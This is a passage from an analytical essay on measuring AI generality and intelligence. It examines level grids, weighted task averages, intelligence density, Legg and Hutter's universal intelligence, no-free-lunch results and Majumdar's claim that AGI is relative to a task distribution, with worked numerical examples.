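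The weak point is G.3, which is so broad, from a handful of human cognitive domains to almost half of them, that a system could go from 5% to 45% without leaving it. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish them using other scales, such as autonomy and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. Calculating the percentages also requires counting the domains, whose boundaries are partly conventional.

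The five levels don't specify how good "mastery" or success has to be, either. ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies for G.3 because it can complete tasks such as translation, advice and finding information. It would have succeeded at fewer of them if success meant matching the median professional. A tester has to set a standard of performance before counting the tasks on which a system meets it, so a scale of generality can't replace the performance scale. Lassiter and Bent conflate the two scales when they describe Morris and colleagues' five performance levels as gradations of generality.

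### From a grid to a continuous plane

Another solution is to drop the levels and use percentages for both dimensions. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, does this in its chapter *Intelligence*. One dimension is the share of skilled people that a system outperforms, and the other is the share of cognitive tasks on which it does so. The chapter recommends statements such as "it outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks" instead of arguments about whether a system is "human-level".

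According to the chapter, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, outperforms 100% of people on roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks, while GPT-4 outperforms about 50% of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of tasks. These figures are only illustrative, as the chapter cites no test that produced them and no list of tasks for calculating them.

A single point also leaves out much of what the plane could show. According to the chapter, GPT-4 matches or slightly exceeds unskilled people on a broader range of tasks than it beats half of skilled adults on. The imaginary system with ten scores is at the 50th percentile or above on 70% of its tasks, the 90th or above on 30%, and the 99th on 10%. A complete description is therefore a curve showing how the share of tasks on which a system meets the standard falls as the standard rises. If two systems' curves cross, ranking them requires deciding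 whether breadth or quality matters more.

Measuring generality as a percentage of tasks requires a list of tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues discuss several candidate lists, though for measuring jaggedness. O*NET, a United States database of occupations, has 232 work activities, and ESCO, a European one, has about 14,000 skills. If one entry on each list corresponded to what AlphaZero does, its share would be 0.43% on the first and 0.007% on the second. On a list of ten broad mental abilities, AlphaZero would be placed either at zero or at 10%, which is a thousand times the chapter's figure.

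Lists of mental abilities are short and come from research on human cognition, but they can miss skills that only machines have, and a high score may not mean that a system does real work well. Lists of job skills are easier to interpret, but long ones are unwieldy, short ones are somewhat arbitrary, and jobs change as AI spreads. A tester could instead use records of what people ask AI to do, which would follow demand closely but lag behind what systems could do and shift with the economy. None of these lists covers all cognitive tasks, and any measure of this kind has the problem that its scores depend on the list chosen.

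### Superintelligence and transformative AI

The *Intelligence* chapter puts superintelligence in the upper right corner of the plane, where a system outperforms 100% of people on nearly 100% of cognitive tasks. Because a percentile can't go above 100, a system that narrowly beat the best person at every task would be at the same point as one that was a thousand times better. However, the definition that the chapter takes from Nick Bostrom requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance.

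Genewein and colleagues avoid this by requiring ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This standard is well above level 5 in the original grid, which compares systems with individuals. A system that equalled human experts at everything would be somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Morris and colleagues' version of ASI might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals, which an axis of human tasks would not measure.

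Transformative AI is harder to locate on the plane because it is defined by its effect on society. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that triggers a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Atlas chapter gives two hypothetical systems that might qualify. One outperforms 60% of people on 50% of cognitive tasks, and the other outperforms 99% of people on a critical 20% of tasks. The two systems are far apart on the plane but could have equally large effects.

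Systems at the same point on the grid could also have very different effects. Suppose two systems each outperform 99% of people on 20% of cognitive tasks. One excels at programming, drug design and engineering, the other at pastimes and obsolete crafts. Only the first is likely to have transformative effects. Even a machine with no cognitive abilities can change an economy. *AGI Defined* points out that in the early 1900s, when agriculture was 70% of the world's work, OpenAI's definition of AGI would have applied to the internal combustion engine.

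Transformative AI also conflicts with the principle that potential matters and deployment doesn't. A system that never leaves the laboratory can be a Competent AGI, but it can't be transformative until people use it or its results. That use depends partly on price, which can fall even if the system never improves. On what Genewein and colleagues call a conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many more people could then afford to use the system, although it would still be at the same point on the plane.

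A system's position on the grid still puts some limits on its impact. Morris, Altman and colleagues think that a very jagged system could cause major changes in society well before its general floor reached the level of AGI, if its strengths were in the right sectors. They consider this much less likely for a model whose floor is still Emerging, because even if it is excellent at mathematical reasoning, most uses also require at least some memory and planning.

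## How could output quality and breadth of input be turned into a number?

A tester can divide the inputs a system might receive into kinds, such as chess positions, French sentences and tax questions, and score the system's output quality on each kind from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the task allows). The tester can then average these scores, or choose a threshold and report coverage, the share of kinds on which the system meets that threshold.

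### A chess engine and a generalist

Suppose a test has ten kinds of input, one of which is chess. A chess engine scores 1 on chess and 0 on the other nine, while a mediocre generalist scores 0.5 on all ten.

| | Chess engine | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten kinds | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.4 | 10% | 100% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.8 | 10% | 0% |
| Average after splitting chess into eleven kinds | 0.55 | 0.50 |

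The generalist's average is five times the engine's. The generalist has higher coverage at a threshold of 0.4, but the engine has higher coverage at 0.8. Neither threshold is wrong, because the quality needed depends on the task. A half-right translation may be enough to order dinner, but half-right instructions for a drug dose are worse than no instructions.

The average is the area under the curve of coverage against the threshold, from 0 to 1. The engine's curve is flat at 0.1, so its area is 0.10. The generalist's curve stays at 1 up to a threshold of 0.5 and then drops to 0, so its area is 0.50. Curves with different shapes can have the same area. A system that scores 1 on five kinds and 0 on the other five also averages 0.50, although it would be very different to use.

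For the last row of the table, the tester replaces "chess" with eleven narrower kinds, such as openings, endgames and blitz games. The engine now scores 1 on eleven of twenty kinds, so its average rises to 0.55 and it overtakes the generalist, though neither system has changed. Ten kinds of chess would have been enough, since 10/19 is about 0.53, and with nine the two systems would tie. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since a test written by chess coaches might well have eleven kinds of chess and a single kind called "languages".

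### Four choices

The tester could undo the split's effect by keeping the total weight of chess at one tenth, so that each of the eleven kinds counts for 1/110. The engine's average would go back to 0.10. But the tester has to decide that chess deserves a tenth, and the engine wins again if chess gets more than half. Dividing the inputs and weighting them are therefore separate choices, and giving every kind the same weight is still a choice of weights. The weights could be based on wages or demand, or on how simple each environment is to describe, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that any selection of problems will bias the result, so a test can add evidence about a system's intelligence but can't be conclusive.

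A third choice is how to make quality comparable between tasks. It isn't obvious what 0.5 at chess has in common with 0.5 at translation. Suppose system A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at translation, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. If the tester then scores chess against a stronger opponent, and this halves both chess scores, A's average falls to 0.375 and B's to 0.425, which puts B ahead although neither system has changed.

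Wang explains that being able to compare things doesn't guarantee a unit for measuring them. He would report a system's rank, which is the percentage of systems it beats among those it has been compared with. Rank needs no unit, but it depends on which systems are in the comparison. A system that beats 80 out of 100 others has a rank of 80. If developers release another 100 systems and it beats all of them, its rank rises to 90 even though it hasn't improved. Some pairs also have no order. The chess engine is better at chess and the generalist is better at everything else, so ranking them still requires weights.

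The last choice is how much help to allow. The generalist might score 0.5 with a one-line instruction, 0.7 with five worked examples, and 0.8 after an engineer spent a week on its harness, all with the same model. If one system is scored after a week of engineering and another with only a one-line instruction, the difference between their scores mostly reflects the engineer's work.

### Averaging over an environment of tasks

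In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence, which they consider too vague to test. They also compare models' scores on ARC-AGI and LMArena, which records what people prefer, and find that a model that does better on one doesn't necessarily do better on the other.

Their definition starts with a "task environment", a set of tasks together with a probability for each. A model's generality is its expected performance on a task drawn from that environment:

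generality = sum over all tasks of (probability of the task × performance on it)

This is the weighted average again, with probabilities as the weights. Dhar and colleagues also argue that the average doesn't require a permanent list of important tasks, because the environment can change as people find new uses for models. They argue that it doesn't require an inner quantity called intelligence that explains the scores, either.

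In one illustration, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and can't find one that fits their conflicting demands. The third optimises average performance across all three and succeeds. If the first robot scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the third scores 0.7 at each sport, the first has the higher average on handball and badminton (0.90 against 0.70) but the lower average across all three sports (0.63 against 0.70).

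The third engineer succeeds because the story supplies the right list. If badminton had a probability of 0.6 and the other two sports 0.2 each, the first robot would score 0.74 and win. Dhar and colleagues require a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but a sample can only represent a particular environment, and they don't say which one to use. This seems the most serious objection to the definition, because choosing the weights was the original difficulty.

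Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the average can't predict what happens when the mix of tasks changes. They therefore order tasks by difficulty and look at how success is spread along that order. In their conclusion, they describe generality as "the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks". This describes what people want better than their first formula does, because an average doesn't measure consistency.

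They also give a statistical argument for testing on many tasks. Using n independently drawn tasks instead of one cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n. This is right, but in their final formula the error shrinks with the total number of questions, which implies that more questions per task can make up for having fewer tasks. An earlier line of the same proof includes a separate error from differences between tasks, which extra questions can't reduce, but the final formula omits it.

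The missing term matters a lot in practice. Suppose a model's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a tester has 40,000 right-or-wrong questions to use. With 4 tasks of 10,000 questions each, the typical error in the estimated average is about 0.15. With 100 tasks of 400 questions each, it is about 0.03. The final formula treats the two tests as equally precise. A benchmark with many questions can therefore still be a poor test of breadth if it covers few tasks or similar ones, such as eleven kinds of chess, which are closer to one task than to eleven independent ones.

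### Using only inputs and outputs

An average does not define what counts as a good output. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) try to define intelligence using only a system's inputs and outputs. They borrow the idea from black-box testing in engineering, where testers check a product without seeing how it works. Under such a definition, thinking differently from humans would not disqualify a machine from being intelligent.

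They first define skill. For each possible input to a task, they rank the possible outputs by how close each brings the system to its goal. A system is skilful if it usually picks outputs near the top of the ranking, across all inputs, so skill is coverage with a threshold, applied to the inputs of a single task. A skilful chess system, for example, would have to choose a move likely to lead to victory in more than some set percentage of positions.

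But skill defined this way can't be the whole of intelligence, as Sritriratanarak and Garcia show with a lookup table. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a programmer could store the best move for each. The table would play perfectly, with 100% coverage, but it would only look up stored moves.

Their full definition therefore adds up several weighted terms. One measures how closely the system's internal model matches the world. Another measures how close its plans come to its goals, divided by the time it takes to choose those plans. The rest measure how much the model, the planning and the speed improve with experience. The world-model term is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 for a mismatch of 1 and 0.2 for a mismatch of 4, and it falls towards 0 as the mismatch grows.

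A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell whether a system has an internal model of the world. Two systems could give identical answers to every question while one used a model and the other looked them up in a table, yet the formula would require different scores for them. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit they haven't described how to measure the terms, and think an objective, absolute test is probably impossible. Testers could at best judge a system relative to their own understanding.

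Even with the measurements in hand, the planning term can favor a worse plan that was found quickly, because it divides closeness to the goal by planning time. If the weights are all 1, a plan that scores 0.9 for closeness and takes 10 seconds to find gets 0.09, while a plan that scores 0.2 and takes 1 second gets 0.2. Switching from seconds to minutes also multiplies this term by 60 without changing the world-model term, so the weights have to compensate for the unit of time.

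### Penalising stored answers

A measure can penalize a lookup table for the storage it needs. One such measure, intelligence density, is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Outputs are independent if knowing one gives little help in predicting another, so a program can't raise its score by rephrasing the same sentence.

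A multiplication table for single digits, for example, has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits. The logarithm of 100 to base 2 is 6.6, so the density is 6.6/700, or about 0.009. A table for all pairs of numbers up to 99 has 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits each, or about 140,000 bits, and its density is roughly 0.0001. This is about a hundredth of the smaller table's density, even though the larger table gives a hundred times as many answers.

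The method taught in school needs the small table plus some rules for carrying, perhaps 800 bits in all. With two-digit numbers, its density is 13.3/800, or about 0.017. With hundred-digit numbers, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible pairs and the density is about 0.83. The density keeps rising as the numbers get longer because the description stays the same length. This measure distinguishes generalising from memorising, and it doesn't depend on how similar the system is to a person.

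Density works badly as a measure of generality, though, because it doesn't reward covering more domains. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits produces a million independent outputs in one domain. Its density is 19.9/1,000, or 0.020. Adding a second program of the same length, with another million outputs in an unrelated domain, gives two million outputs from 2,000 bits, so the density falls to 20.9/2,000, or 0.010. Adding the two logarithms instead of the two counts would keep the density at 0.020, but the second domain would still add nothing to the score. For the same reason, a multiplication program will usually score higher than a human brain, which needs an enormously longer description.

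The proposal also includes a yes-or-no test of whether the density grows without limit as inputs get longer. A brain and a multiplication program can both pass, so the test avoids the unfair ranking but loses most of the information about breadth. The formula also doesn't measure correctness. A program that makes the same carrying mistake every time could have the same density as one that multiplies correctly, so output quality still needs a separate score. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a system, so a tester has to use the length of a known description, which may be much longer.

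### Charging for help

A system can succeed without much generality by relying on storage or on help from people. Engineers could have turned Deep Blue into a translator by replacing all of its hardware and software, but nobody would credit Deep Blue with the result. A measure can account for this by discounting success according to how much the tester had to modify or instruct the system.

For each goal, the tester tries modifications of every size and records the best output quality the system achieves with each amount of help. The tester then multiplies this curve by a discount factor that shrinks as the amount of help grows, and finds the area under the result. The final score is a weighted sum of these areas over all goals. Trying every modification is impossible, so a practical version allows only written instructions and measures help by their length.

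Suppose the discount factor halves with every 100 words of instructions. System A produces nothing useful until it gets 100 words, and then reaches a quality of 0.8. System B reaches 0.6 after only 10 words but never improves. A scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, and B scores 0.6 × 0.93, or 0.56. If the factor halves only every 1,000 words, A scores about 0.75 and B about 0.60. An office that writes its instructions once and uses them for years might prefer the slower discount, while someone who asks a different question every few minutes might prefer the faster one.

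The main objection is that different kinds of help, such as a sentence of advice, a gigabyte of training data and a new chip, are hard to measure on one scale. Even for text, length is a poor measure of help, because "the answer is 42" gives away the answer in fewer words than almost any useful explanation. Testers can keep instructions from giving away answers like this by fixing the instructions before they choose the test questions.

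Keeping only the best result can also reward luck. Suppose a system guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions, and its guesses change whenever the wording of the instructions changes. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right on any one attempt, but a tester who tries 1,000 wordings and keeps the best has about a 62% chance of seeing a perfect score. To detect this, the tester needs to try the chosen wording on a second set of questions that nobody used to find it.

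### Contributing to a task or completing it

Even with a fixed amount of help, it matters whether a system finishes a task or only does part of it. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a forum thread, defines horizontal generality as the ability to contribute to many tasks, and vertical generality as the ability to complete a task efficiently with minimal outside help. Calculators and search engines have horizontal generality, while animals and plants have vertical generality.

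The discussion uses three example tasks: inventing and deploying a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and being a cat, which includes catching mice and raising kittens. Horizontal generality is the number of these tasks a system can contribute to. A calculator scores 2 because it can contribute to the first two, a cat scores 1 because it can contribute only to the third, and a superintelligence scores 3. Vertical generality is the share of a task's mental work that a system can do by itself. If building a skyscraper involves 200 pieces of mental work and the calculator can do 10 of them, its vertical generality for that task is 5%. The cat's vertical generality for being a cat is nearly 100%, since it does essentially all the mental work involved.

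By the horizontal count, a calculator is twice as general as a cat, which shows that a system should get little credit for merely contributing. The count also depends on how finely the list divides tasks, like the average in the chess example. One commenter found the distinction too imprecise to make predictions with, and others disagreed about what counts as help and what counts as part of the environment. An AI that improves its own software still needs people to supply electricity and maintain its hardware. But a cat also needs air and food that it didn't make, and people don't count the air as help. One suggestion was that an AI that earned money and paid for its own electricity and computing would be about as independent as an animal.

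The distinction is still useful because success at the parts of a job can be a poor guide to success at the whole. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If it works alone, can't correct its mistakes and makes them independently of one another, it completes the job correctly about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a person checking every step, the same system might finish nearly every job. Scoring the steps separately would give 0.95 in both cases, while scoring the finished job would give 0.36 without the checker and close to 1 with one.

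## Can performance be averaged over every possible task?

Any finite list of tasks favours some systems over others, depending on which tasks it includes and how it weights them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided selecting tasks by defining a score that averages performance over every task a computer could simulate. They started by condensing expert definitions of human intelligence into one informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

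### From a sentence to a formula

The agent is the system under test, and the environment is everything it interacts with. In each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program. Each environment sets a goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, through what it rewards.

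In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, always guessing one head is right half the time, and always guessing two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices can improve by changing its guess.

When rewards are added up, which agent scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid a separate setting for how much future rewards count, so they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The rewards in each environment then determine how much early and late success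 count.

Legg and Hutter also need a weight for each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so the weights can't all be equal. They base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

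Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes simplicity precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies how it behaves. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

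Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ.

Deep Blue scores very low because nearly all of its success comes from chess, which gets little weight as a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that records which rewards followed which actions, usually repeats the best action, and acts at random 10% of the time. A version that also looks two rewards ahead should score higher still. In their playground example, the simpler program rests at the bottom of a slide, which earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, over the first two rounds. The version that looks ahead climbs, which earns nothing in the first round but lets it slide down for 0.25 in the second.

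AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The scale doesn't use a human baseline, and Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

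### A three-environment example

Suppose only three environments exist, with K of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is perfect in the simplest and useless in the other two, while agent B is fair in the simplest and good in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.8 |
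| Universal intelligence | | | 0.25 | 0.225 |

A wins narrowly. But a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. If the shortest program for the first environment takes 4 bits on another machine, that environment's weight falls to 0.0625. A's score drops to 0.0625 and B's to 0.15, so B wins although neither agent has changed.

The example is simplified. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and a new reference machine would usually change the length of more than one program.

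### Computing K

Nobody can calculate a system's exact universal intelligence because, like intelligence density, it depends on a shortest description that no general procedure can find. To show that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out all shorter ones, and some of those may run forever without the tester being able to tell that they will never finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, even though they can check for only some patterns, and nobody thinks the definition should be limited to those they can check. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time, such as Levin's Kt.

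José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the C-test, a set of letter puzzles similar to those in IQ tests. The series "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a difficulty of 12 and continues with g. Kt is computable, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo's *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) quotes an estimate that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs. A later approximation of universal intelligence avoids the search by generating random programs and testing agents on them. The tester then knows the length of one program for each environment, but not whether a shorter one exists.

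This objection seems manageable, because approximation is normal in measurement. But there must be a definite quantity to approximate, and the dependence on the reference machine casts doubt on whether there is one.

### Choosing the reference machine

Changing the machine has a limited effect on K. If one machine can imitate another with a translation program of 10 bits, switching between them adds at most 10 bits to any K. This hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Hernández-Orallo points out that short programs carry most of the weight, and a constant number of bits matters most for them.

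Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change with the reference machine, so they proposed using only simple ones. They expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent systems. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of machine can push even AIXI's score close to zero, which is a strong reason not to rely on that expectation.

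The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, is nearly the most intelligent possible on some reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

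If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, no choice of weights could reverse their ranking. Over all computable environments, this never happens. Leike and Hutter showed that whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. So even the advantage of the agent that looks ahead on the slide depends on the weights.

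Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. The theorems show that some machines produce absurd rankings, but they don't show that two sensible machines would often disagree. However, nobody has managed to define a sensible machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily others could simulate them, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from a standard one. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that somebody still has to choose the standard.

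A limit on translation length might not exclude the bad machines. One of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the translation in one direction needs at most 7 bits. The length in the other direction depends partly on the length of the policy's description, which is very short for a policy like "do nothing".

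### The weight of simple environments

The third objection is that an agent can score well by mastering a few trivial environments. In the example with three environments, the simplest has about 62% of the total weight, so agent A wins despite failing in the other two. A 20-bit environment would have a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Such agents sometimes fail through bad luck. In one example, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asking "Yes or no?" each time, and hands over the note whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes, but this time the man shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. They want a measure that still favours the player who spotted the pattern, and simple environments do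 this on average because they rarely contain such surprises.

The objection is also weaker for groups of environments than for single ones. Hernández-Orallo gives an example in which programs consist of four-bit characters, one of which marks the end. There is one 4-bit program and about 38 billion 40-bit programs. Each 40-bit program has about one 69-billionth of the weight of the 4-bit program, but together they have 56% as much weight as it does. Under another coding, almost all the weight could go to the shortest programs. So how much simple environments dominate depends partly on how the tester encodes programs.

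Complexity is also a poor guide to difficulty. An environment could produce very complicated observations and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept this and weight by complexity anyway, since the agent has to work out what kind of environment it is in. Hernández-Orallo thinks a test should give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones.

### No free lunch

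A more radical criticism is that no weighting can make general intelligence a workable concept, because no method is better than any other on average. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, show that this is true if every assignment of outputs to inputs is equally likely.

Suppose there are three inputs, and the correct output for each is 0 or 1, so there are eight possible assignments of outputs. A learner sees the outputs for the first two inputs and has to predict the third. One method repeats the second output, and another predicts its opposite. Whatever the learner saw, exactly two of the eight assignments fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Averaged over all eight assignments, both methods are therefore right half the time, as is any other method. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version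 of the theorem that states the general error rate. With ten possible outputs, every method is wrong, on average, on 90% of the inputs it hasn't seen.

The result is correct, but it assumes a world of pure noise, in which past outputs give no information about future ones. If the two constant assignments, 000 and 111, instead have a probability of 0.3 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.4 equally, then repeating the second output is right about 73% of the time and predicting its opposite only about 27%. Repeating does better because it fits the pattern in this world, where outputs tend to match.

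Patterns are extremely rare if all assignments are equally likely. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most about one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Ordinary photographs and text can be compressed by far more than that, so the data people care about do not resemble a random draw from all possible data. The same paper argues that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple.

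Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because its weights aren't uniform. Hernández-Orallo (2019) similarly argues in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that general intelligence would be impossible if all outputs were equally likely, but that some agents can be better than others in general if the weights are based on programs. The criticism is still right that every learner needs some built-in preference about which patterns to expect, so a system can be general in a world with structure but not in every conceivable world.

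### Realistic goals and measured difficulty

AIXI's preference for simplicity also gives little guidance to a system that has to work on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by such an agent, because a system that starts with knowledge about roads would drive much better. That system would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving, but this wouldn't matter to its passengers.

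Goertzel instead weights environments by how likely an agent is to encounter them. His informal definition of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter quote, is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". His formal version from 2010 separates goals from environments, with one set of weights for environments and another for the goals that matter in each. The score, which he calls pragmatic general intelligence, is the weighted sum of how well the agent achieves those goals. An agent for Earth can then get most of its score from goals such as finding food or repairing a roof, even if the shortest programs that describe those goals are long.

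Goertzel adds a separate measure of intellectual breadth, based on how evenly an agent's success is spread over combinations of goal and environment. He converts the successes into shares that add up to 1 and takes their entropy, a standard measure of spread. With four equally weighted combinations, an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0 bits, and an agent that does equally well in all four has a breadth of 2 bits. An agent that scores 0.05 in all four has the same breadth as one that scores 0.9 in all four, so breadth has to be read alongside the total score.

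This is a better description of what most people want from a general system, but it means giving up on a universal scale. Instead of choosing a reference machine, somebody has to decide which goals and environments are realistic. Few people have an opinion about reference machines, but they can at least inspect this decision and argue about it. A farmer, for example, could object that the weights neglect farming.

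Hernández-Orallo keeps the abstract approach but redefines a task's difficulty as the length of its shortest acceptable solution, where an acceptable solution is a policy that reaches a set level of performance. The complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward is now trivial, because a policy that does nothing solves it. An environment that never gives a reward has infinite difficulty and is excluded. He argues that this is the proper extension of the C-test, where the program that generates a sequence is both the task and the solution.

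At each level of difficulty, he gives every policy of that length the same weight. For each policy, he considers the tasks it solves, with simpler tasks counting for more. The agent's success on these tasks gives a result for that difficulty, and the final score is the sum of the results over a range of difficulties. In 2019 he called this policy-general intelligence. The total can't grow without limit, because no agent can solve a task more difficult than its own length. If it did, the agent itself would be a shorter solution, so the task would be less difficult than assumed.

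Suppose a policy is acceptable if it earns at least 0.5, and the shortest acceptable policies for the three environments are 2, 10 and 20 bits long. Agent A then succeeds at one level of difficulty and agent B at two, so B scores higher, 2 to 1. Lengthening the program for the first environment from 2 bits to 4 no longer affects this result, as long as the shortest acceptable policies stay the same length.

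The choice of reference machine still matters, since the length of a policy depends on the language it is written in. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the weights within each level of difficulty also depend on the machine. But a bad choice of machine can no longer give almost all the weight to one trivial environment, because that environment counts at only one level. Finding the shortest acceptable policy can take an enormous amount of computing, but he thinks testers should accept this because they do it only once, while designing the test. He also considers a few tasks of known difficulty more useful than thousands of uninformative ones.

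### Is generality always relative?

Goertzel and Hernández-Orallo still have to choose weights. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this choice is unavoidable, and that a claim such as "this system is AGI" is undefined unless it specifies a distribution of tasks. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness to small changes. Whether a system meets them depends on the set of tasks, the probability of each task, the measure of performance and the resource budget.

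His central theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes one task that the system does well and another that it does less well. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes when all the probability is on the first task and fails when it is all on the second.

This follows almost directly from the definition, which already includes the distribution. The proof also relies on distributions that contain a single task. Deep Blue would meet the breadth condition if the only task were chess, but most people would conclude from this that the condition fails to measure breadth. A definition could require the distribution to cover many different domains. The proof also skips some of the nine conditions. For example, transfer requires a system to improve through experience with other tasks, and setting a pass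 mark between two scores doesn't show that it has.

Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose the breadth condition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and a system fails on 3%. If a tester replaces 1% of the distribution with a task the system can't do, the failure rate rises to just under 4% and the system still passes. The tester would have to replace more than 2% to make it fail. Only a system already at the limit could fail after an arbitrarily small change.

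Another theorem, on robustness, is wrong as stated. According to it, a system fails the robustness condition if some permitted change to the tasks lowers its performance on any nonzero share of them. But the condition allows lower performance on a certain share of tasks. If that share is 5% and the change lowers performance on 1%, the system still meets the condition. The proof works only when the allowed share is zero.

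For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar proves that a system's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. A system that scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and 0.1 on the last can therefore guarantee an average of only 0.1. The theorem also implies that a standard can be independent of the distribution, although Majumdar concludes that none can. If a system scores at least 0.8 on every task, it averages at least 0.8 under every distribution over the list. Requiring a minimum score on every task is very strict and still depends on which tasks are listed, but it doesn't require weighting them.

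Majumdar's last main result is that no program can decide for every system whether it is AGI, which would also prevent a system from certifying itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas his definition limits each system to a fixed budget. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed budget, a tester could in principle run the system on every task. If the list is too long for this, a sample may be good enough. If a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from a known distribution and the system fails 3% of them, the typical error in that estimate is about half a percentage point.

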